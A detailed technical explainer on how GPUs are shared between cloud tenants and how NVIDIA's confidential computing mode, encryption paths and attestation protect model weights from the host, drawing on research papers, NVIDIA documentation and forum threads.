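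Kubernetes can also allocate hardware partitions. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes a driver that lists MIG partitions as a separate device class, and the driver's developers contrast the partitions' hardware-level isolation with time slicing. The same number in a price list can therefore refer to a hardware partition or only to a share recorded by the scheduler.

### Which resources tenants share

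In the table, "separate" means each tenant has its own part, "in turn" means tenants use the same part one after another, and "at once" means they use it at the same time. The MIG column covers partitions given to containers, and the vGPU column covers time-sliced vGPUs.

| Resource | Passthrough | Time slicing | MPS | MIG | vGPU | One model server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | separate | in turn | at once | separate | in turn | at once |
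| L2 cache | separate | in turn | at once | separate | in turn | at once |
| GPU memory (capacity) | separate | at once | at once | separate | separate | at once |
| TLBs | separate | in turn | at once | last level at once on the A100, others separate | in turn | at once |
| GPU driver | separate | at once | at once | at once | separate, above a common host layer | at once |
| Host memory | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
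| GPU power budget | separate | in turn | at once | at once | in turn | at once |

"At once" in the memory rows means that tenants compete for space and bandwidth, not that they can read each other's data. Page tables keep the contents apart, except in the model server. "In turn" is weaker separation than it sounds, because one tenant can find traces that the previous one left in a cache.

### Which modes work with confidential computing

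Confidential mode needs passthrough. The exact rules depend on the chip generation and the software release, and NVIDIA's own pages disagree in places.

| Mode | Support in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Passthrough, one GPU | Yes, on Hopper and Blackwell |
| Passthrough, several GPUs | Yes: eight on Hopper, with unencrypted NVLink traffic; up to eight on Blackwell, with encrypted NVLink traffic |
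| Time slicing inside one confidential virtual machine | Not among the features NVIDIA excludes |
| MPS | No, as of August 2025; NVIDIA may add it |
| MIG | No, on Hopper and Blackwell |
| vGPU | No, on Hopper and Blackwell |
| One model server | Yes, inside one confidential virtual machine |

The entry for MPS comes from NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its version 580 drivers. That release also allowed several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* is stricter and requires all the GPUs on the host to go to a single confidential virtual machine, so no second tenant on the server has a GPU from which to time accesses to the shared main memory.

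NVIDIA's reference architecture of May 2026 rules out using MIG with confidential computing, although its product page says that confidential computing securely isolates each MIG instance on Blackwell and Hopper. The technical documents are better evidence than the product page, and a customer's failed attempt supports them. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the customer reported that MIG had worked on the machine before but no longer worked once confidential mode was on. The reply was that "MIG + CC is not currently supported". In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that NVIDIA's first white paper on the subject had listed several tenants per GPU as a use case and the later one had dropped it.

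Google Cloud's G4 machines use the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU. IT-Online reports fractional G4 machines and a preview of confidential ones. If NVIDIA's documents are right, no G4 machine can be both fractional and confidential.

Newer systems extend protection to larger units. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA describes one protected domain that covers a rack of 72 GPUs, but does not mention protecting parts of a GPU. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates Confidential Bare Metal, NVIDIA's mode for dedicated servers, to 21 October 2026.

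A partition can't attest itself either. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacturing. The key identifies the whole GPU, so a partition has no separate identity with which to sign a report. NVIDIA could in principle add the partition's boundaries to a report that the GPU signs, but Hopper and Blackwell don't currently offer confidential partitions.

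### When the boundary fails through an ordinary bug

An attacker doesn't need a side channel if the software around the GPU has a security flaw. Wiz found one such flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Each time a GPU container started, the toolkit ran a helper program with high privileges on the host. That helper accepted settings from the customer's container image, and one setting could make it load code the customer had supplied. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.8. An earlier container escape through the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, needed two rounds of fixes because the first, in September 2024, was incomplete.

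Such an escape breaks tenant isolation under time slicing, MPS and container-based MIG, because all three rely on the host to enforce it. If each tenant has a virtual machine, the attacker still has to defeat the hypervisor or, with vGPU, the manager program. NVIDIA has had to fix security flaws in that manager too.

Another ordinary failure is to leave one program's data in memory for the next program to read. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaif of the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs did this with local memory, a small, fast working area beside the compute units. A spy program that ran right after a language model could copy what remained. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the spy collected about 5.5 megabytes each time the model launched work on the GPU, or about 181 megabytes per query to a model with 7 billion parameters. That was enough to reconstruct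 the model's reply with high precision. The flaw affected chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it on NVIDIA's. Manufacturers could fix it by clearing local memory between programs, but that would not prevent timing attacks.

### Two tenants, half a GPU each

Suppose companies A and B each rent "0.5 GPU" on the same A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Both believe that they are isolated.

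If the scheduler only records the fraction and nothing enforces it, B can allocate 60 gigabytes, and A's program may then fail for lack of memory. B still can't read A's data through normal memory accesses, but the two take turns on the same compute units and caches. A software memory limit would stop B from taking A's 40 gigabytes but change nothing else. Under MPS, a fault in B's program could also end A's, even with each company limited to 50% of the compute units.

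With two MIG partitions of 40 gigabytes each, company B can't take company A's memory, slow its cache or crash its program. Each company gets three-sevenths of the compute units, slightly less than half. If the partitions go to containers, A's isolation also depends on the host's kernel, driver and container toolkit. With vGPU, each company has its own kernel and its own 40 gigabytes of memory, but the two take turns on the compute units.

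A could check what device its program sees. Under MIG it should be a partition with 40 gigabytes, while a fraction without a memory limit usually shows the full 80. This check can catch careless wording by an honest provider, but it is weak evidence if the provider is dishonest, because the host's driver supplies the device information and the partition can't sign an attestation report to confirm it.

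If A trusts the provider and fears only B, it can ask for a MIG-backed vGPU with a whole partition to itself. This gives A a separate virtual machine and separate memory paths, although some timing leaks may remain. If A also distrusts the provider, none of these ways of sharing a GPU is enough, and it has to rent a whole GPU in confidential mode.

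## How a confidential GPU protects data from its host

Company A distrusts its cloud provider, so it has rented a whole GPU in confidential mode. The provider's administrators still run the server and its hypervisor. They should no longer be able to read A's model or data, but the GPU can't ensure this by itself.

### Why the GPU needs a protected CPU

A model's weights are unencrypted on the CPU side before they reach the GPU. In an ordinary virtual machine, the host could copy them there or alter the driver that sends them to the GPU. Wang and Oswald found that most GPU trusted execution environments rely on a CPU trusted execution environment to protect the driver.

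NVIDIA requires either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Both run a whole virtual machine in memory that the CPU encrypts with a key the hypervisor never holds. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP, a newer version of SEV that also protects the memory from tampering.

The confidential virtual machine fully controls the GPU and holds the keys for its traffic, so an attacker who breaks into it can also reach the GPU's contents. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's technologies. Their own study, which IBM Research and Ohio State University presented at MLSys 2026, reconstructs how the H100's confidential mode works and tests what the host can still see.

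Academic researchers proposed confidential GPUs before NVIDIA sold one, but they couldn't change the chips. Graviton (2018), which required changes to the GPU's command processor, could only be tested in emulation. NVIDIA built on a feature its GPUs already had for films, a protected region of memory that holds decoded video. If an engine reads from this region and then tries to write outside it, the GPU raises a fault. Only the secured display engine is exempt. On the Ampere generation, NVIDIA adapted this feature into a partial mode that kept data secret, but not code, and protected the integrity of neither. Hopper was the first generation to protect the secrecy and integrity of both code and data.

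### What changes when the mode is on

The operator turns on confidential mode by setting a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The change takes effect at the next reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory. After that, most of the GPU's memory is in a protected region, and a small part stays open.

A firewall on the PCIe link blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Compute units that use the protected region can't access memory outside it, and only engines that encrypt the data can copy it out. A faulty or malicious kernel therefore can't simply write the weights to memory that the host can read.

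NVIDIA also closes several management and debugging routes. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU turns off a debugging port called JTAG and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A server's separate management computer, which technicians can log in to remotely, still gets basic information about the GPU's health but has no path to the tenant's data.

Most CUDA programs run unchanged. The exceptions include programs that need outside devices to access protected memory directly. For example, GPUDirect RDMA lets network cards exchange data with a GPU without going through the CPU, and NVIDIA lists it as incompatible in its August 2025 release notes.

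Developers can also choose a DevTools mode, which keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. Because the operator sets the mode, a dishonest operator could start A's GPU in DevTools mode or with no protection. A can detect this by checking the GPU's signed report, which the next section explains.

Data inside the protected region is unencrypted, and the compute units process it at their usual speed. The GPU relies on access control to protect data there and on encryption everywhere else.

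### The engines and their keys

Four kinds of component do most of the security work on an H100.

| Component | Role in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware before running it |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Agrees on a secret with the driver and takes its management commands over an encrypted channel |
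| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and clears memory |
| Copy engines | Encrypt data that leaves the protected region and decrypt data that enters it |

NVIDIA publishes little about these components, so Gu and colleagues worked out their roles by adding logging to the open-source parts of the driver and comparing the results with patents. Some details are still uncertain. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA's engineers said the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but the patents describe SEC2 as doing this. Gu and colleagues point out that both components are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference doesn't affect security.

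Before any data moves, the driver and the GPU create shared keys in a session that follows the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up secure connections. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both get the same master secret. The host carries these messages and can read them, but it can't feasibly calculate the secret from them. It could still try to impersonate the GPU, so the driver also has to check the GPU's certificate.

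The master secret then yields 44 keys on an H100. The eight copy engines use 32 of them, four per engine, because ordinary programs and the operating-system kernel have separate keys for each direction of transfer. The GSP and SEC2 use six each. With separate keys, a program that learns the key for its own data can't use it to forge the kernel driver's commands.

The keys last only as long as the session. If the driver shuts down, they are lost, and the GPU won't start a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. NVIDIA therefore tells customers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded between jobs.

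### One batch of weights on its way to the GPU

Suppose A's program has just decrypted a batch of weights in the confidential virtual machine's private memory. The GPU can't read them there, because the CPU keeps devices out of private memory. The virtual machine therefore sets aside shared memory, known as a staging buffer or bounce buffer, that both the GPU and the host can read.

The CUDA driver encrypts the weights piece by piece with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using a 256-bit key. For each piece Pᵢ, the cipher takes the key K and a number called an initialization vector (IV), which must never repeat under the same key. It produces the encrypted piece Cᵢ and an authentication tag Tᵢ:

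(Cᵢ, Tᵢ) = AES-GCM(K, IVᵢ, Pᵢ), where IVᵢ₊₁ = IVᵢ + 1

The driver puts the ciphertext Cᵢ and its tag Tᵢ in the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them over PCIe, recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key, and writes the decrypted weights into the protected region only if the tags match. If the host has changed even one bit, the tags differ and the transfer fails. Results return by the reverse route, encrypted under a different key.

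Data copied from a GPU to a confidential virtual machine is decrypted in small pieces. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 gibibytes this way and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption software, each handling about 517 kilobytes. At that size, one gibibyte of weights would need about 2,000 pieces.

A host that can't read or change the pieces could still try a replay attack, in which it saves a valid piece and sends it again later. For example, it could send piece 7 in place of piece 9. Piece 7 is genuine and has a correct tag, but the GPU keeps its own count and decrypts whatever arrives ninth with the ninth IV, so the tag check fails. The same check catches missing or reordered pieces. The host can therefore interrupt the transfer but can't swap one part of the model for another without being detected.

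This protection depends on never using the same IV twice with one key. If an IV were reused, an attacker could compare the two encrypted messages and learn how their contents are related. An IV has 96 bits, and NVIDIA's software can replace a key before its IVs run out. However, the August 2025 release notes list this key rotation as unsupported on Blackwell and in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, customers must restart the virtual machine to get new keys. NVIDIA warns that a well-placed attacker could collect a large amount of data encrypted under one key and try to break it.

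The evidence for this route is good but incomplete. NVIDIA's white paper describes it, and Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA driver fetch the copy engines' keys and call an encryption library. But part of the driver is closed-source, so they couldn't confirm how it protects every item, including kernel code and the settings used to launch a kernel.

### Clearing the memory afterwards

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends SEC2 commands to overwrite it with zeros. It signs them with a key it shares with SEC2, which checks the signature before acting. The host can't alter these commands, but it can read them, because the driver doesn't encrypt them.

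SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, and it sends unprotected signals to report that a piece of memory is clear. A host that forged such a signal might cause the driver to reuse memory too early. Old data would still probably reach only another program in customer A's virtual machine, since no other customer is using the GPU. A reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the GPU goes to the next customer.

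### What the host can read from the registers

Control registers are small storage cells that hold a GPU's settings and status. They appear to the host as a 16-megabyte block of addresses called BAR0. On an ordinary GPU, an administrator can use blocks like this to change settings and reach the GPU's memory.

Gu and colleagues scanned the whole block on an H100, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. Each scan took about 4.2 million reads.

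| Result of a read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall cut the number of non-zero fields from about 333,000 to 1,042. That is strong evidence that it works as a filter, but the scan can't show that the remaining fields are harmless. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of the registers do, and Gu and colleagues want it to explain why the remaining fields have to stay visible. The number of readable fields could also be higher than 1,042, because a visible register that contains zero looks the same as a hidden one. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still change.

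### Six data paths and what they reveal

Model weights are only part of the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues identified six data paths and examined the protections on each, using a server with AMD processors and one H100 assigned to a confidential virtual machine.

| Data path | What has protection | What the host can still see or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Encrypted commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes |
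| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted data | How long each transfer takes |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted reports | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically | Encrypted data and commands, apart from signed set-up commands | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
| Memory clearing | Signed commands | The commands and completion signals |
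| CUDA programs, their data and kernels | Uncertain, because part of the driver is closed-source | Uncertain |

The first path leaked the most information. The driver encrypts each command to the GSP but leaves its header unencrypted in shared memory, where the researchers could read it from the hypervisor. The header shows how many queue slots the command takes up, which is often enough to identify the type of command when it takes up more than one. The host can also change the pointers that mark which command comes next, which might let it reorder, repeat or skip commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity but do not report carrying out such an attack.

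The timing leak is coarser. The researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so someone watching the channel could tell large transfers from small ones without decrypting anything.

While unified memory is being set up, the host could use an exposed queue to redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands. SEC2 checks that the driver signed the commands, so it should reject any that the host wrote itself. After set-up, commands for moving pages are encrypted.

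The researchers didn't obtain the equivalent of A's weights, prompts or keys from any of these findings. On the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That context can help an attacker. AES-GCM doesn't hide a message's length, so the host can see how much data moves and when. If a model server copies results back after every token, the host may be able to tell how long its replies are.

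Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and making transfer times constant or adding noise to them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, and later versions may behave differently. NVIDIA had already given memory clearing its own pair of keys between versions. One of these keys was still unused, and the researchers suspect that NVIDIA will eventually use it to encrypt the clearing commands.

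### What each generation encrypts

The table covers NVIDIA's main data-centre systems.

| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU | Inside the protected domain |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted |
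| NVLink between GPUs | Plain | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Plain | No encryption in NVIDIA's documents | Protected, but encryption is unclear |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts only PCIe traffic. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a reply confirms that a physical attacker could compromise data on NVLink, but adds that equipment for reading its proprietary signals may be hard to get.

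Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but software support came later. According to the August 2025 release notes, a confidential virtual machine could still use only one Blackwell GPU. Later, a user in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirmed that eight B200s worked together with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists the feature for both the B200 and the B300.

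Blackwell was also supposed to remove the need for staging buffers. With direct encrypted I/O, the PCIe hardware encrypts the traffic, and the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory once the virtual machine has accepted the GPU as trustworthy. The driver no longer has to decide which items to encrypt, so it is less likely to leave some exposed. The drawback is that the virtual machine has to trust the GPU with direct access to its memory. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the method.

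Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct encrypted I/O as an available alternative in one part of their white paper and as a future one in another. Later evidence favours the second description. Gu and colleagues report that driver version 590 supported only staging buffers on both generations, and that Linux first gained support for direct encrypted I/O in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid still found staging buffers in use when they tested B200s with version 595 for their June 2026 paper.

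Sources also disagree on memory encryption. Wang and Oswald list it among Hopper's features, but NVIDIA's engineers left the H100's HBM unencrypted because it is in the same package as the processor, which they considered safe from common physical attack tools. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) correctly describes the H100's HBM as unencrypted. It also reports that the Blackwell B100 added HBM encryption, though its tests covered only the H100. Asad and Grunseid write that the B200 keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and assumed the security guarantees hold.

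NVIDIA's documents support neither claim about Blackwell. The August 2025 release notes mention encryption between the GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the processor's package, and not for the B200. The white paper's account of Blackwell covers encryption on PCIe and NVLink but not in HBM. This doesn't prove that the B200 lacks HBM encryption, but customers should assume that its HBM is unencrypted unless NVIDIA documents otherwise.

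The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA says is in full production, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs with a single protected domain. According to StorageReview, it encrypts data in transit on every bus. NVIDIA promises that its confidential computing protects GPU memory, but that protection could come from access control alone, as it does on the H100. Customers also depend on fewer companies, because NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs.

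### AMD and Google

Many descriptions of confidential GPUs mention AMD because its CPUs can run the confidential virtual machine, but AMD's own AI accelerators don't necessarily offer the same protection. In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues judged that NVIDIA had the only accelerator trusted execution environment reaching the market on a large scale.

Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and rents them out in its own cloud, so a customer who uses them there relies on one company as both chip designer and host. With a confidential NVIDIA GPU in the same cloud, Google runs the server but NVIDIA holds the signing keys for the GPU's identity. A customer who wants protection from Google itself therefore needs to know who attests to a TPU's state and which links and memory the TPU encrypts.

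### What the threat model leaves out

NVIDIA's threat model for Hopper and Blackwell assumes an attacker who may control the host's software, record traffic on the PCIe link, replay old data or try to install older, vulnerable software. Gu and colleagues add that the attacker may try to load altered firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, or unplug it.

Sophisticated physical attacks are outside the threat model. NVIDIA aims to stop an attacker who places a recording device on the PCIe link or the connections to main memory, but not one who opens the GPU's package to probe the HBM inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The H100 does not encrypt its HBM, so the data there is safe only as long as that judgement holds. The CPU's memory is easier to reach, and researchers with physical access have already defeated its protections.

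Nertney and Mandakolathur don't mention attackers who time memory accesses or encrypted transfers, even in their list of exclusions, so customers should not assume that a confidential GPU protects against them. Under the heading "Side-Channel Attacks", they discuss the server's management computer and the debugging port, and they discuss performance counters separately.

The threat model, like that of NVIDIA's container architecture, does not cover an operator who shuts the workload down. The keys for the virtual machine's and the GPU's memory are in hardware that the hypervisor cannot read, and a shutdown or reset destroys them. A host that shuts the workload down therefore ends A's service but does not get the keys to A's data.

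## How a GPU proves its state before a model's key is released

The cloud provider controls the server that company A rents, so A needs evidence beyond the provider's word that the GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and is in confidential mode. Attestation provides this evidence. The GPU signs a report of measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings, and a verifier compares them with known-good values. A releases the key that decrypts its model only if the measurements match.

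Secure boot is a related check inside the GPU, in which each component verifies NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. The components start in the order FSP, GSP, SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite. A remote customer learns nothing from this, and old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Authentication shows which device is at the other end of a connection, but not what firmware it runs. Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, but it doesn't help if the key goes to the wrong machine. Attestation lets a remote party find out what a machine is running and refuse to send it the key.

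### From the fused key to the signed report

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key that it derives at startup, not with the identity key that NVIDIA fuses into it at the factory. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory loads and checks the first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to derive the attestation key pair, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. If that firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, which needs a new certificate.

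A verifier must check that the attestation key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. Gu and colleagues intercepted the evidence on an H100 and found a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Holds the public key that checks the report | GPU |
| Device identity | Identifies this particular GPU | GPU |
| Provisioner | Belongs to the authority that signed the device's identity | Driver |
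| Model | Links the provisioner to the root | Driver |
| Root | Signs itself and anchors the chain | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The verifier replaces the root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false root with a chain of false certificates below it.

A genuine certificate can become untrustworthy, for example after a key leaks, so the verifier checks the certificates with NVIDIA's revocation service. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists three possible responses (good, revoked and unknown), each with a period of validity. The request can include a nonce, a random number used only once. The service's signed response should contain the same number, and the attestation result records whether it does, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. Without this check, an attacker could save a "good" response and replay it after NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

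The verifier sends the GPU a fresh nonce, a number used only once, and the GPU signs it together with its measurements, so an old attestation report doesn't pass. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component or setting. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

The verifier uses these versions to fetch NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It first checks the signature and certificate chain of each manifest. Let v be the reported versions, mᵢ the hash in record i, and Gᵢ(v) the set of values that the manifests allow for that record. The measurements pass if

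mᵢ ∈ Gᵢ(v) for every record i.

If any record fails, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If all pass, the customer can mark the GPU as ready for work.

A GPU can fail attestation even if it hasn't been attacked. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so attestation can fail after the repair.

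It is also unclear how much of the driver the "driver" measurements cover. A user asked about this on NVIDIA's forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The measurements may include the GSP's firmware, which usually ships with the driver but runs on the GPU. The rest of the driver runs on the CPU inside the confidential virtual machine, so a customer should rely on the CPU's measurements, not the GPU's, to show that nobody has altered that part.

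### Who checks and who decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published common terms for these exchanges in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document is informational and doesn't prescribe a particular protocol.

| Role | What it does | Company A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential virtual machine and its GPU |
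| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | The attestation service |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The key broker |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce honest evidence | The CPU maker and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good values | NVIDIA for GPU firmware, A for its own software |

The verifier's policy defines what counts as good evidence, and the relying party's separate policy defines what a machine with a good result may receive. A hospital and a games company could accept the same verifier's result and draw different conclusions.

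Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier.

Confidential Containers, the open-source software in NVIDIA's zero-trust architecture, combines the two. NVIDIA describes seven steps:

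1. A workload needs a model key, so an attestation agent in its virtual machine contacts the key broker.
2. The agent collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker forwards the evidence to the attestation service.
4. The attestation service applies its policy and reference values. It can pass specialised evidence, such as the GPU's, to NVIDIA's or Intel's verification service.
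5. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token that records the result.
6. The agent uses the token to request a particular key. The broker fetches the key and delivers it to another component in the virtual machine, the Confidential Data Hub.
7. The data hub passes the key to the container, which decrypts the model in protected memory.

The service needs both chips' reports. It uses the CPU's report to check what software will receive the key, and the GPU's report to check whether the GPU is protected.

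### A server with old firmware

In this example, the developer of the hospital's secret model runs the attestation service and the key broker. Its hypothetical policy accepts two real VBIOS versions, 96.00.61.00.01 and 96.00.BC.00.01. Gu and colleagues' H100s ran the first, and NVIDIA requires at least the second for Protected PCIe, its eight-GPU mode on Hopper.

The server that the scheduler picks still has version 96.00.5E.00.01. The numbers are hexadecimal, so 5E comes before 61. NVIDIA publishes a reference manifest for this version too, according to an IETF wiki page. For simplicity, this example assumes that all three versions fit the same board.

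The virtual machine requests the key and sends its evidence. The CPU's measurements match the developer's values, so the approved software is running. The GPU's certificates are valid and unrevoked, its signature is correct, and the nonce is the one the verifier just sent. The verifier reads the version, fetches NVIDIA's manifest for 5E and finds that every record matches.

At this point the verifier has shown that the GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware that NVIDIA signed. The verifier then applies the developer's own rule:

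96.00.5E.00.01 ∉ {96.00.61.00.01, 96.00.BC.00.01}

The result is negative, so the broker withholds the key. The cloud provider still has the encrypted weights but can't use them. To run the model, it has to update the VBIOS and reset the GPU. The virtual machine then sends new evidence in reply to a new nonce. If the GPU now reports the BC version and the other checks pass again, the broker releases the key.

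### What a lax policy lets through

If the developer had accepted any firmware that matches an NVIDIA manifest, the broker in the example would have released the key. The verifier chooses the manifest by the reported version, so it compares old firmware only with the values for old firmware, and the firmware passes. This is dangerous if the old version has a known flaw, since an attacker who controls the host has a good reason to install it. NVIDIA could still prevent the release by revoking the certificate behind the old manifest, but the developer would depend on NVIDIA to do so in time.

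Another lax policy checks the CPU and ignores the GPU. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes separate CPU and GPU settings in Trustee, the open-source software that provides the key broker and attestation service for Confidential Containers. If the GPU policy accepts everything, the broker could send the key to a virtual machine that passes the CPU check but whose GPU is in DevTools mode or has no protection.

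The broker also has a resource policy, which controls which workloads can have which secrets. Confidential Containers' *Policies* distinguishes this from the attestation policy. If the resource policy gives every attested workload every key, another customer's approved program could get the key to the developer's weights, even if the attestation policy is strict.

Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. Similarly, a policy that accepts any genuine H100 also accepts one that an attacker physically controls and has time to tamper with. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only GPUs whose identities are on a list, but must update the list whenever the provider replaces a card.

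### Who runs the verifier

By default, Trustee sends GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA says this service runs in an attested enclave and returns signed results in a standard format. The service is convenient, but an outage could stop new workloads from getting their keys. NVIDIA also collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity when providing attestation services.

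A customer can run NVIDIA's verifier locally instead. If it runs inside the confidential virtual machine requesting the key, its result is only as trustworthy as that machine, so the broker also needs CPU evidence that the verifier's code is unaltered. Running the verifier on a separate machine avoids this problem if the untrusted host's operator doesn't control that machine. NVIDIA's instructions call for running Trustee in a trusted environment.

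Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can also check GPU evidence with a local verifier, but it still depends on NVIDIA for the reference manifests and revocation status.

Sites without an internet connection need local copies of the manifests and revocation data used in attestation. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that keeps these copies on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA. A disconnected site learns of a revoked certificate only when it updates its copies.

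Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can ask the verifier to attest its own state before accepting its results. Something then has to check the first verifier, and in practice it is usually a person.

### Resets, updates and repeated checks

After a reset, the virtual machine should attest the GPU again before sending it any data, because the provider could have changed the firmware, the mode or the GPU itself in the meantime.

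Driver updates need more planning because a new release can bring new GSP firmware, with new measurements and a new manifest. If the provider updates its servers before the developer updates the policy, uncompromised servers fail attestation and the model goes offline. To avoid this, the developer can add the new version to the policy, wait for the provider to update, and then remove the old version. The example policy allows for this overlap by listing two versions.

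A nonce proves that the GPU signed its report recently, but not that the measurements in it are recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have recorded them much earlier, for example when it started. Repeating the check can reveal a reset into a different state or a newly revoked certificate, and can apply any policy changes made since the last check. But if an attacker takes over firmware that is already running and leaves the recorded hashes unchanged, the next report may look the same as the last one.

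There is no single right interval between attestations. Asad and colleagues use certificates that last for hours in C8s, a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters. To renew one, a pod has to pass attestation again, and renewal fails if its software is no longer on the approved list or its firmware is below the minimum. C8s relies on expiry instead of a separate revocation channel. If certificates last six hours and a serious flaw is discovered just after a renewal, the affected pod can keep its access for almost six more hours.

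External clients need a faster method, but the hardware can't sign a new report for every request. C8s therefore uses what its designers call a freshness beacon. The cluster's certificate service signs the current time, and the server that receives clients' requests has its hardware include this signature in a new report. A client accepts the report only if the signed time is within a set window, typically a few minutes. Many clients can share one report without each sending a nonce.

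### Servers and racks with many GPUs

Each GPU signs its own report, so a customer who uses many GPUs has to collect and check many reports. Birkholz and colleagues call a system made up of several such parts a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others, adds evidence about the device's layout, and sends everything to the verifier.

The server that Gu and colleagues used connects eight H100s through four NVSwitch chips. Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt the traffic between the GPUs, so a compromised switch could read or alter it. The customer should therefore check all 12 devices as well as the CPU. NVIDIA's revocation service covered H100s from July 2023 and added NVSwitch devices in August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*.

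Attestation also matters for network cards that handle unencrypted data or can access protected memory. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network adapters, its BlueField-3 data processing unit and its NVLink6 switch.

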